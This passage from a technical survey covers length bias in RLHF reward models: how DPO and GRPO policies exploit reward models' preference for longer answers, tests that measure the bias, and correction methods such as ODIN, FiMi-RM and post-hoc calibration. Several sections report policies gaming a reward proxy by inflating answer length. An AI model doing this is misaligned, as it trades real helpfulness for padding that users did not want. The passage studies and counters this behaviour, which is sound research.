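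### Length-regularised DPO

Park and colleagues brought a length penalty into DPO by subtracting α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in response y. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp([r(x, y) − α|y|]/β) / Z(x).

Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the ordinary DPO loss with one extra term:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)).

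If the chosen response is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the annotator's choice, and the policy learns less from that pair. With α = 0.01, a pair's weight in the gradient at the start of training is 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.50 without the extra term.

The right value of α depends on how large the bias is. If the reward model adds 0.5 for 100 extra tokens on length alone, an α of 0.005 cancels the bonus. An α of 0.01 would turn it into an equally large penalty on longer answers, including those that need the extra length. Using a single α for all prompts can't avoid this problem if the value of extra words varies between prompts.

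In Park and colleagues' experiments, the regularised models' answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's. GPT-4 compared the answers with the chosen responses in the datasets, and at the same β, regularisation made no statistically significant difference to win rates. Among models with answers of similar length, regularised models trained with a small β improved on ordinary DPO with a large β by nearly 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries. GPT-4's preference for long answers would, if anything, have lowered the regularised models' win rates in the comparisons at equal β.

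Regularisation also changed how training progressed. On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularised model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good ones.

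DPO can also exploit features other than length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used the same regularisation on the summaries and found that win rates still fell once the policy had moved far enough from the starting model. When it had moved only a little, the regularised model did worse than ordinary DPO. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter limits on KL divergence. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity to change relies on the simplest features available. A strong KL penalty may therefore produce shorter answers while making length a larger part of what the policy learns.

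### Rescaling rewards within a group

Many recent training runs use GRPO, in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

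Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, adjust the rewards for length before this step. Their method, group relative reward rescaling, replaces the reward R of each response with

R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With α = 0.33, which they used for mathematics, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward. One twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%. Because the comparison is with other responses to the same prompt, a question that needs long answers doesn't put all of them at a disadvantage.

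Li and colleagues divide rewards instead of subtracting a penalty because subtraction lets a policy make up for a bad answer by being brief. At every strength they tested, subtracting a penalty led to rapid shortening and lower task reward. Under division, a response with a reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, and good responses gain the most from being short. The formula requires nonnegative rewards, so for chat they first subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference through the logistic function.

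They tested the method on chat with two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. For the 8-billion-parameter version, ordinary GRPO raised the average response length on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while GRPO with rescaling raised it only to 1,178. The score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 with ordinary GRPO and to 92.8 with rescaling, so the improvement did not require doubling the length.

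Arena-Hard scores in these runs aren't adjusted for length, but scores on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, are. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 40.1 to 33.9 as its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, even though the same model's Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Rescaling raised the AlpacaEval score to 44.1, with responses of 859 tokens.

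For these chat runs, α was 0.00133, so doubling the length of an average response lowers its reward by about 0.13%. Such a small adjustment can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. If all the responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, small differences in length determine which ones training reinforces. The KL coefficient was also only 0.001, so little else constrained the policy's response length.

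Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found a larger loss of quality when they tested rescaling with larger values of α. On another version of Qwen3-4B, with α = 0.3, responses were 33% shorter than after ordinary training, but the model kept only 75.5% of the average improvement in quality. Ordinary training had lengthened these responses by only 11%, perhaps partly because the count included the model's reasoning, so the rescaled model's responses were about a quarter shorter than the starting model's. Li and colleagues had mainly prevented growth, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. With α = 0.1, Weng and colleagues' model kept 94.1% of the improvement, and its responses were 8% shorter than the starting model's.

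Part of the loss occurred because rescaling pushed good responses below the group average. Suppose a group has two responses, one of 300 tokens with a reward of 0.80 and one of 100 tokens with a reward of 0.75. With α = 0.3, their rescaled rewards are 0.55 and 0.65, so training discourages the better response. Weng and colleagues found that rescaling reversed the sign of 5.1% of advantages in stored responses from a run with a learned reward model. Setting those advantages to zero during training raised the share of improvement kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, with almost the same reduction in length.

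Li and colleagues guard against this by choosing the largest α at which a top-scoring response of average length would still score at least the group's mean in 99.9% of groups. In Weng and colleagues' runs, even α = 0.6 passed that test, yet the model kept only 45.4% of its improvement. The test covers only responses of average length, so a good response that is longer than average can still score below the group's mean.

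Weng and colleagues' alternative computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such responses. The bonus is larger when the positive-advantage responses have similar rewards, and it never changes an advantage's sign. At 32% compression, this method kept 102% of the average improvement on Qwen3-4B and 98% on a second model. About nine-tenths of the net improvement on Qwen3-4B came from creative writing, which GPT-4.1 judged. On a benchmark of precise instructions, ordinary training lowered the score from 29.2 to 26.9, and the new method lowered it to 26.0.

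## Tests for length bias and what they find in recent reward models

Developers can test a reward model for length bias before training a policy on it. This takes fewer resources than waiting for the policy's answers to grow, which happens only after training has exploited the bias. Tests differ in how well they separate length from other features that come with it. The simplest test correlates reward with length across a large collection of responses. Fein and colleagues did this for five reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad responses to varied prompts, and all five correlations were positive. But in a more controlled test, four of the same models were more likely to rank a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer was long.

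### Correlations across prompts and within them

A pooled correlation mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts. Here are some invented scores for three responses to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Short response | Medium response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes tides? | 75 words, reward 3 | 150 words, reward 4 | 225 words, reward 5 |
| How do I appeal a parking fine? | 275 words, reward 2 | 350 words, reward 3 | 425 words, reward 4 |

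For both prompts, 75 extra words raise the reward by 1, so the within-prompt correlation is 1. The pooled correlation is exactly 0 because the second prompt has longer responses and lower scores. That difference in scores is arbitrary, since the comparisons used in training don't determine a prompt's overall score level. Adding 1 to every score for the second prompt would leave the optimal policy unchanged but raise the pooled correlation to 0.52. Subtracting 1 would lower it to −0.33.

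Lamparth and colleagues found that a published length correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. Within prompts, however, the four newer models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in size than before.

The within-prompt correlation between length and reward is the more relevant measure because best-of-N and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues computed it on 64 responses per prompt from a small language model. On AlpacaEval, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 across the five uncorrected reward models. Singhal and colleagues' models from 2023 had average correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The prompts and responses differ between the studies, but length seems to explain much less of the reward in the newer models.

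A reward model can be biased even when the average correlation between length and reward is low. If the correlation is 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, it averages zero, but training would still lengthen some answers and shorten others. A high correlation doesn't prove bias, because the longer responses may contain more of what the user asked for.

### Holding length constant with a regression

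Regression can separate the effect of length from the effects of other measured features, as in Movva and colleagues' estimates of what annotators prefer at a fixed length. The best-known application is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* to compare language models. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's responses to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model. Because this judge tends to favour longer responses, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's.

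They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices. With a fixed baseline, it is

P(model preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ(x)),

where Δ is the model's response length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference and γ(x) measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline. The coefficients θ, φ and ψ are specific to each model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, they set Δ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

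Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1, and a model's responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Instruction difficulty aside, the judge prefers the model 57% of the time. At equal length, the predicted rate is σ(−0.5), or 38%, so the model's lead came entirely from its longer answers.

Controlling for length made win rates much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Length control narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

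Length control also raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to prefer longer responses, so close agreement with them doesn't show that the adjustment removed all length bias.

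A length-controlled win rate measures a particular judge's preference for a policy's answers, not the bias of the reward model used to train the policy. Controlling for length also removes everything that length predicts about the judge's choices, including credit for useful content that takes more words. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplifying assumption.

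The estimate can go wrong in other ways. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both long and short answers from each model, a condition AlpacaEval doesn't check. If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate the result at equal length. Fein and colleagues add that an adjustment learned across all prompts may not hold for the responses to a particular prompt.

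A developer could also game the regression by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where they beat the baseline at a similar length. All the losses would then come from very short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

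Matching responses by length requires no formula. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, the version of AlpacaEval in which Hu and colleagues chose reference answers about as long as the answers they were testing. Matched answers can still differ in formatting or vocabulary, so the method controls only for length.

### Accuracy when the better response is shorter

A more direct test checks how often a reward model prefers the better response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits the pairs in RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, by whether the better response is longer or shorter than the worse one. A reward model that favors longer responses should do worse when the better response is shorter. But the two groups contain different questions, so a lower score on one group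 could also mean that its questions are harder.

*RM-Bench* (2024) solves this problem by using the same questions in both conditions. Its pairs cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the original responses are detailed and use Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. A language model rewrites each one in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and the other short. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The better response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons and the plainer style in the three "hard" ones. In the other three, the styles match.

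Shinoda and colleagues ran both tests on three reward models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | RewardBench, better response longer | RewardBench, better response shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, same style | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
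| INF-ORM (70 billion) | 96.7 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 |

On RewardBench, only FsfairX shows a clear sign of length bias. On RM-Bench, all three models score about 40 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. Even the 70-billion-parameter model does little better than guessing when the worse response has the more elaborate style.

Not all of this loss comes from length. Each split has three pairings: in one the responses differ only in length and detail, in another only in formatting, and in the third in both. The nine individual comparisons can therefore separate the effect of length from that of Markdown, which the easy and hard averages combine.

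An unbiased reward model would score about the same on hard and easy comparisons, so a high score on the hard ones alone doesn't show that a model is unbiased. After one length correction, FsfairX's accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, because the corrected model had started to favour the plainer response.

### Rewriting a response to change its length

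The most direct way to isolate the effect of length is to change only the length of a response. Language models can easily make such rewrites, but they tend to change other things as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a feature that should have no effect on reward: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone who compared the original with the rewrite would attribute the gain to the first letter.

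Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them correctly shows no effect. For length, the procedure lengthens a short response and then shortens the result, or does the reverse for a long response. In both cases the estimated effect is

reward of the longer rewrite − reward of the shorter rewrite,

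averaged over many responses. The original response drops out of the calculation.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the feature under test. The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length. The researchers told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter but change nothing else, which is impossible to follow literally. Lengthening an answer usually adds facts or explanation, and shortening it removes some.

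A second rewrite reduced the measured effect of length on the rewards for eight randomly sampled answers from a Reddit forum. With one rewrite, the longer text scored higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. With two, it scored higher in five, and the average difference was 0.002. For example, an answer that listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives scored 0.134. The lengthened version scored 0.174, and shortening that version again lowered the score only to 0.163.

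Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. Across the reward models they tested, comparing long with short responses in the original data gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it first appeared.

But the double rewrite can also underestimate the effect of length. The second version of the solid-state drive answer still explained that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices, details that weren't in the original list. If shortening doesn't undo all of the lengthening, the two rewrites differ less in length than long and short responses usually do, and this smaller difference causes part of the drop in the estimate.

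Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite, and their reward models still favoured the longer version in about 60% of pairs. The two studies are compatible if length has a modest effect on these models' rewards, smaller than raw correlations imply.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the altered response higher, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Both are necessary because a reward model and people can have the same skew rate and still disagree on many pairs. If people prefer the longer response in 40 pairs out of 100 and a reward model prefers it in a different 40, both have a skew rate of 40% but they disagree on 80 pairs. For flattery, reward models and people had similar skew rates but disagreed on about 40% of pairs.

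The same difficulty affects tests for dialect bias, which also compare a text with a rewritten version of it.

### Long correct answers against short wrong ones

Fein and colleagues' length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be much more verbose, adding explanation and context but keeping the same answer. These versions averaged 477 words.

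For each problem, the researchers recorded whether a reward model scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, and then whether it scored the verbose correct solution above the same incorrect one. A reward model whose scores depend only on correctness should be equally accurate in both comparisons.

The next table lists the results alongside the same models' correlations with length. The pooled figures are rank correlations on RewardBench 2, and the within-prompt figures are ordinary correlations averaged over prompts. Three of the models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training procedure but use different base models.

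| Reward model | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K | Accuracy, concise correct | Accuracy, verbose correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
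| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are similar in length. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions comes from scoring the longer text higher, which in this test was the correct one. If the researchers had lengthened the incorrect solutions instead, its accuracy would probably have fallen well below 50%.

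The four newer models are much better at identifying correct solutions, but all of them lose accuracy when those solutions are verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B loses 25 points, so on at least a quarter of the problems it scored the concise correct solution above the wrong one but the verbose version below it. Skywork-Llama-8B, which topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper, loses 7.5 points.

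A developer would not have detected this from any of the correlations. The pooled correlations are all positive, which is the wrong sign for the four newer models, and a developer who penalised length in response could have made the problem worse. The within-prompt correlations on GSM8K are close to zero for the same four models, even though they come from the same kind of problem. The sampled solutions probably varied much less in length than the rewritten ones, and a solution's length may also have been related to whether it was correct.

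The verbose solutions come from a single rewrite, so they may differ from the concise ones in more than length. An 8-billion-parameter model can make a mistake while expanding the steps of a solution, and a reward model should penalise that. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore reflect worse solutions. A double rewrite, or a new check of every step in the verbose versions, would help determine how much.

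### What the test requires of a reward model

Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to respond to length, as long as verbosity alone doesn't lead it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose a reward model gives correct solutions 3 points more than incorrect ones and subtracts 0.2 points for every 100 words. A correct solution with 300 extra words loses 0.6 points but still beats the incorrect one, so the model passes. Among correct solutions, though, its reward has a perfect negative correlation with length.

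Requiring zero correlation between length and reward would rule out this model, even though its small penalty for length is reasonable, since few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem. For other requests, such as a detailed travel plan, the better responses will often be longer, and a reward model with no correlation would miss something users value.

The weaker standard also misses biases that matter in training. A reward model that adds 0.5 points for verbosity would pass just as easily, because it would still score a concise right answer above a verbose wrong one. But once most of a policy's answers are correct, the bonus decides which ones score higher, and a weak KL penalty magnifies its effect. A policy trained on these rewards could therefore become wordy even though the reward model passed the test.

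Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' errors to overcorrection, since developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers. The base model also seems to matter, because the three Skywork models share a training procedure but lose 7.5 to 13.9 points. On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, however, all three still scored longer responses somewhat higher, which may be justified if those responses were more helpful. A single adjustment for length that offsets the penalty in mathematics would also strengthen the preference for longer answers to open-ended requests.

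## Methods for correcting length bias

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed penalty, α, per unit of length from a trained reward model's scores. Shinoda and colleagues set α to 0.001 per character, a common choice, so 1,000 extra characters lower the score by 1 point. The effect of that reduction depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 was 0.005 points for DeBERTa, 2.8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. The same penalty would therefore outweigh everything else in DeBERTa's scores but affect Skywork-Qwen-8B's far less.

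A fixed length penalty pushes every reward model to favor shorter answers, including newer models that already score verbose correct answers too low. More elaborate methods first try to separate length from quality. Some change the preference pairs, others change how the reward model is trained, and the rest adjust the reward model after training.

### Pairs that separate length from content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) adds pairs of responses that differ in either length or content, because the two usually change together in ordinary preference data. A language model rewrites existing responses, changing either the length while keeping the meaning or the content while keeping the length. To change the content, it might remove details, substitute different information or replace a figure of speech with a literal description. Kim and colleagues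 sort responses into five groups by length and treat those in the same group as equally long.

The earlier answers about boiling an egg illustrate both kinds of pair. "Boil it for nine minutes" and "When you are boiling an egg, the right time to boil it is nine minutes" differ in length but not in content. The second answer has the same number of words as "Boil it for six minutes for a runny yolk or ten for a firm one", but contains less information.

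The method looks for pairs where length drives the preference. Given responses A and B, it produces K versions of each that differ in length but keep the same meaning. It then compares each version of A with the original B, and each version of B with the original A. If more than half of these 2K comparisons reverse the original preference, it flags the pair as biased. Kim and colleagues then retrain the reward model on rewritten pairs. They report that this reduced length bias and led the policy to write more concise responses.

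Training a reward model on pairs of equally long responses does little to remove a length bonus it has already learned, even though length can't explain the preferences in those pairs. Suppose the reward is q + b · length, where q is the model's estimate of quality. When two responses are equally long, the length terms cancel in the difference between their rewards, so the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair doesn't depend on b. Equal-length pairs help indirectly by teaching the model to recognise quality, which leaves less for length to explain in other pairs. Pairs with the same content but different lengths affect b directly. For example, if their labels favoured the longer response half the time, the loss on those pairs would be lowest at b = 0.

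The method fails if the rewrites change more than they should. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, it added details. A reward model trained to treat the two versions as equally good would also learn to ignore useful details. Equal-length responses can also differ in formatting or tone, so a preference between them may not reflect content.

### Separate scores for quality and length

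ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the reward model instead of the data. Most reward models have a single final layer, or head, that outputs the score, but ODIN has two, one for quality and one for length. Training reduces the correlation between the quality score and length, and developers discard the length head before using the reward model to train a policy.

Several later methods build on this design or use it as a baseline. The design's main weakness is that the discarded length score may include a legitimate preference for longer answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested both ODIN and balancing, which removes pairs until longer responses win as often as they lose, on WebGPT. The last row of the table shows their own method, which weights length according to the prompt.

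| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN each reduced the error rate by at least 25 points on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, but more than doubled it on pairs where people had chosen the longer one. Some increase was unavoidable because the ordinary model's low error rate on these pairs came partly from its bias. A model that always picks the longer answer would make no errors on them. Overall accuracy fell, probably in part because the held-out labels also favour longer answers.

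### Weighting length by prompt

Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the prompt. Someone who asks "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" probably wants a direct answer, while a request for an explanation may need several paragraphs. Their method keeps both heads and adds a third, which sees only the prompt and decides how much length should count. The reward is

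r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · v(x, y),

where q is the quality score, v is the length score and w is the weight for prompt x. Suppose a long answer has q = 1.0 and v = 1.0, and a short one has q = 1.2 and v = 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, the long answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. With a weight of 0.1, the short one wins by 1.22 to 1.10.

The training loss has four parts. The first fits the combined reward to the preference pairs, and the second fits the quality score q and the length score v to them separately. The third is |ρ(q, length)| − ρ(v, length), where ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. Minimising it reduces the linear correlation between q and length and strengthens the one between v and length. The fourth keeps the weights of the two heads perpendicular so that they use different information. The extra heads add only 0.75% to the time needed to score a response.

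The error rates in the table don't show that the third head identifies which prompts need long answers. Bu and colleagues split the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer answer, so two pairs with the same prompt could fall in different groups. In a more informative second experiment, they lengthened the chosen responses and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and used the difference in accuracy to measure how much a reward model relies on length. Across four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, their model's reliance on length followed the human ratings more closely than the ordinary model's or ODIN's did.

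Bu and colleagues' method improved on ODIN and balancing more consistently than on an ordinary reward model. With Llama 3 8B as the base model instead of Vicuna-7B, it reached an accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model. It also did slightly worse than the ordinary model with Vicuna-13B and on Stack Exchange pairs. It beat ODIN and balancing in all these tests.

They also trained policies with PPO. Responses averaged 198 tokens before training, 261 after training on the ordinary reward model, and 228 after training on the prompt-weighted one. When GPT-4o compared the two trained policies, it preferred the prompt-weighted policy in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28%, and the rest were ties. A preference for length can't explain this result, because the ordinary policy's responses were longer. Against the ordinary policy, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons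 and lost 31%, and the policy trained with balancing won 25% and lost 45%.

The weight w(x) is learned from the same labels as the rest of the model, so it can reintroduce some of the length bias. If annotators overvalue length on a certain type of question, the third head can learn to overvalue it too.

### Learning the shape of the length bonus

A correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If responses of 50, 100 and 150 tokens have rewards of 1, 2 and 1, the correlation between reward and length is zero, even though length determines the reward. A method that only minimises the correlation with length would leave this pattern in place.

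Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the shape of the relationship before removing it. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts by training an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias. Next, a small neural network learns to predict the rewards from length alone. Its prediction, r̂, can follow any curve, and training makes it correlate with the actual rewards as strongly as possible. Finally, the reward model continues training with the loss

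−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|.

The first term keeps the rewards consistent with people's choices, and the second penalises any correlation with the fitted curve. In the example above, the small network could predict 1, 2 and 1, which correlates perfectly with the rewards, so the penalty would be at its maximum. The reward model's length bias changes as the model changes, so the two networks take turns, each training for eight steps at a time.

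In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, rewards rose steeply and almost linearly with response length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that is large enough to cancel the length bonus in short responses would therefore overcorrect longer ones.

The FiMi-RM experiments used 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to train reward models. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, FiMi-RM raised accuracy from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the rejected response was longer, and lowered it from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the chosen response was longer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. ODIN had a weaker effect, with 59.5% accuracy on the first group and 78.6% on the second. With Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM raised accuracy on the first group from 47.6% to 66.4%, and overall accuracy by about a point.

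The correction also helped when Zhao and colleagues used the Qwen reward models to pick the best of eight responses. The length-controlled win rate against the starting model's ordinary responses was 68.3% with the ordinary reward model (averaging 148 tokens per selected response), 71.4% with ODIN (115 tokens) and 72.6% with FiMi-RM (125 tokens). After DPO on pairs that each reward model had labelled, the win rate was 58.6% for the ordinary model and 62.2% for FiMi-RM, and average length fell from 254 to 174 tokens.

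FiMi-RM uses one curve for all prompts and computes the correlation over batches that mix prompts, so arbitrary differences in reward between prompts can distort the curve. The penalty also removes any legitimate preference for length that follows the curve, and Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the true correlation between preference and length is zero.

### Subtracting the expected reward at each length

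Developers can't always retrain a reward model, especially if it is someone else's. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct the scores instead. They assume each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. Using a collection of scored responses, they estimate the average score at each length and subtract it.

Locally weighted regression estimates the expected reward at a given length by fitting a straight line to the rewards of the responses closest to that length. A response at distance d from the target length gets the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where D is the distance to the edge of the window containing these responses, so closer responses count for more. The line's value at the target length is the estimated expected reward.

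Suppose a 500-character answer scores 1.2 and a 1,500-character answer to the same prompt scores 1.8. The longer answer leads by 0.6. To estimate the expected reward at 1,500 characters, take that answer together with a 1,300-character response that scores 1.0 and a 1,700-character response that scores 1.2. If the window extends 400 characters in each direction, the answer itself has a weight of 1 and the other two have weights of about 0.67. Because the lengths are evenly spaced, the height of the line at 1,500 is just the weighted average:

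(0.67 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.8 + 0.67 × 1.2) / 2.34 ≈ 1.4.

If the same calculation gives 0.4 at 500 characters, the corrected rewards are 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 for the long answer and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 for the short one, so the short answer now scores 0.4 higher.

With only three responses, the one being corrected strongly influences its own estimate. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a single response had almost no influence because the collection had about 300,000 responses and each fit used the nearest third. They also repeat the fit several times, giving less weight to responses whose rewards are far from the curve. The calculation takes about 30 seconds on one processor. The individual fits are straight lines that together trace a curve, although Zhao and colleagues classify the method as linear.

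Across 33 reward models, the regression raised the average RewardBench score by 2.7 to 3.0 points, depending on the window width. Applying a fixed length penalty before the regression increased the gain to as much as 3.1 points. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, compared with 0.209 for the fixed penalty alone.

The gain in accuracy is partly due to the benchmark. The shorter response is the correct choice 60% of the time on RewardBench, so lowering the scores of long responses tends to raise accuracy there whether or not those scores were too high. Huang and colleagues got their best average result by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which makes a reward model favour shorter responses. A developer can also adjust this multiplier for prompts that call for long or short answers.

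They also tested whether corrected rewards produce better policies. Reward models scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. The table gives each policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and its average response length in characters. The GRM model here has 8 billion parameters.

| Starting model and reward model | Original rewards | Corrected rewards |
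|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8%, 2,404 | 51.4%, 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0%, 2,438 | 50.5%, 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8%, 2,365 | 69.5%, 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2%, 2,106 | 70.5%, 1,780 |

The method assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers really are better, the regression subtracts their advantage as if it were bias. This correction left FsfairX favouring the plainer response on RM-Bench.

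Fitting one line to scores from several prompts can also miss the length bias within each prompt. In the invented example of tides and parking fines, a straight line through all six scores is flat, so subtracting it would leave the bias on each prompt unchanged. A local fit can follow more of the pattern, but it still can't distinguish an effect of length from a difference between prompts that tend to get long answers and those that tend to get short ones.

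### Removing a direction from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation of a response instead of its final score. The representation is a list of numbers, called activations, that the last layer computes and the reward head turns into a score. They start with pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one verbose and one concise. They subtract the average activations of the concise solutions from those of the verbose ones to get a direction that represents verbosity. They scale this direction to length 1 and call it a probe, p.

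To correct a response with activations h, they remove the part that lies along the probe:

h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p.

Here p · h measures how strongly the model represents the response as verbose, and α = 1 removes the component along p completely. If the reward head is a single linear layer with weights u, the score changes by −α(p · h)(u · p). The factor u · p measures how much the head rewards verbosity and is negative if the head penalises it, so the same procedure can correct either bias.

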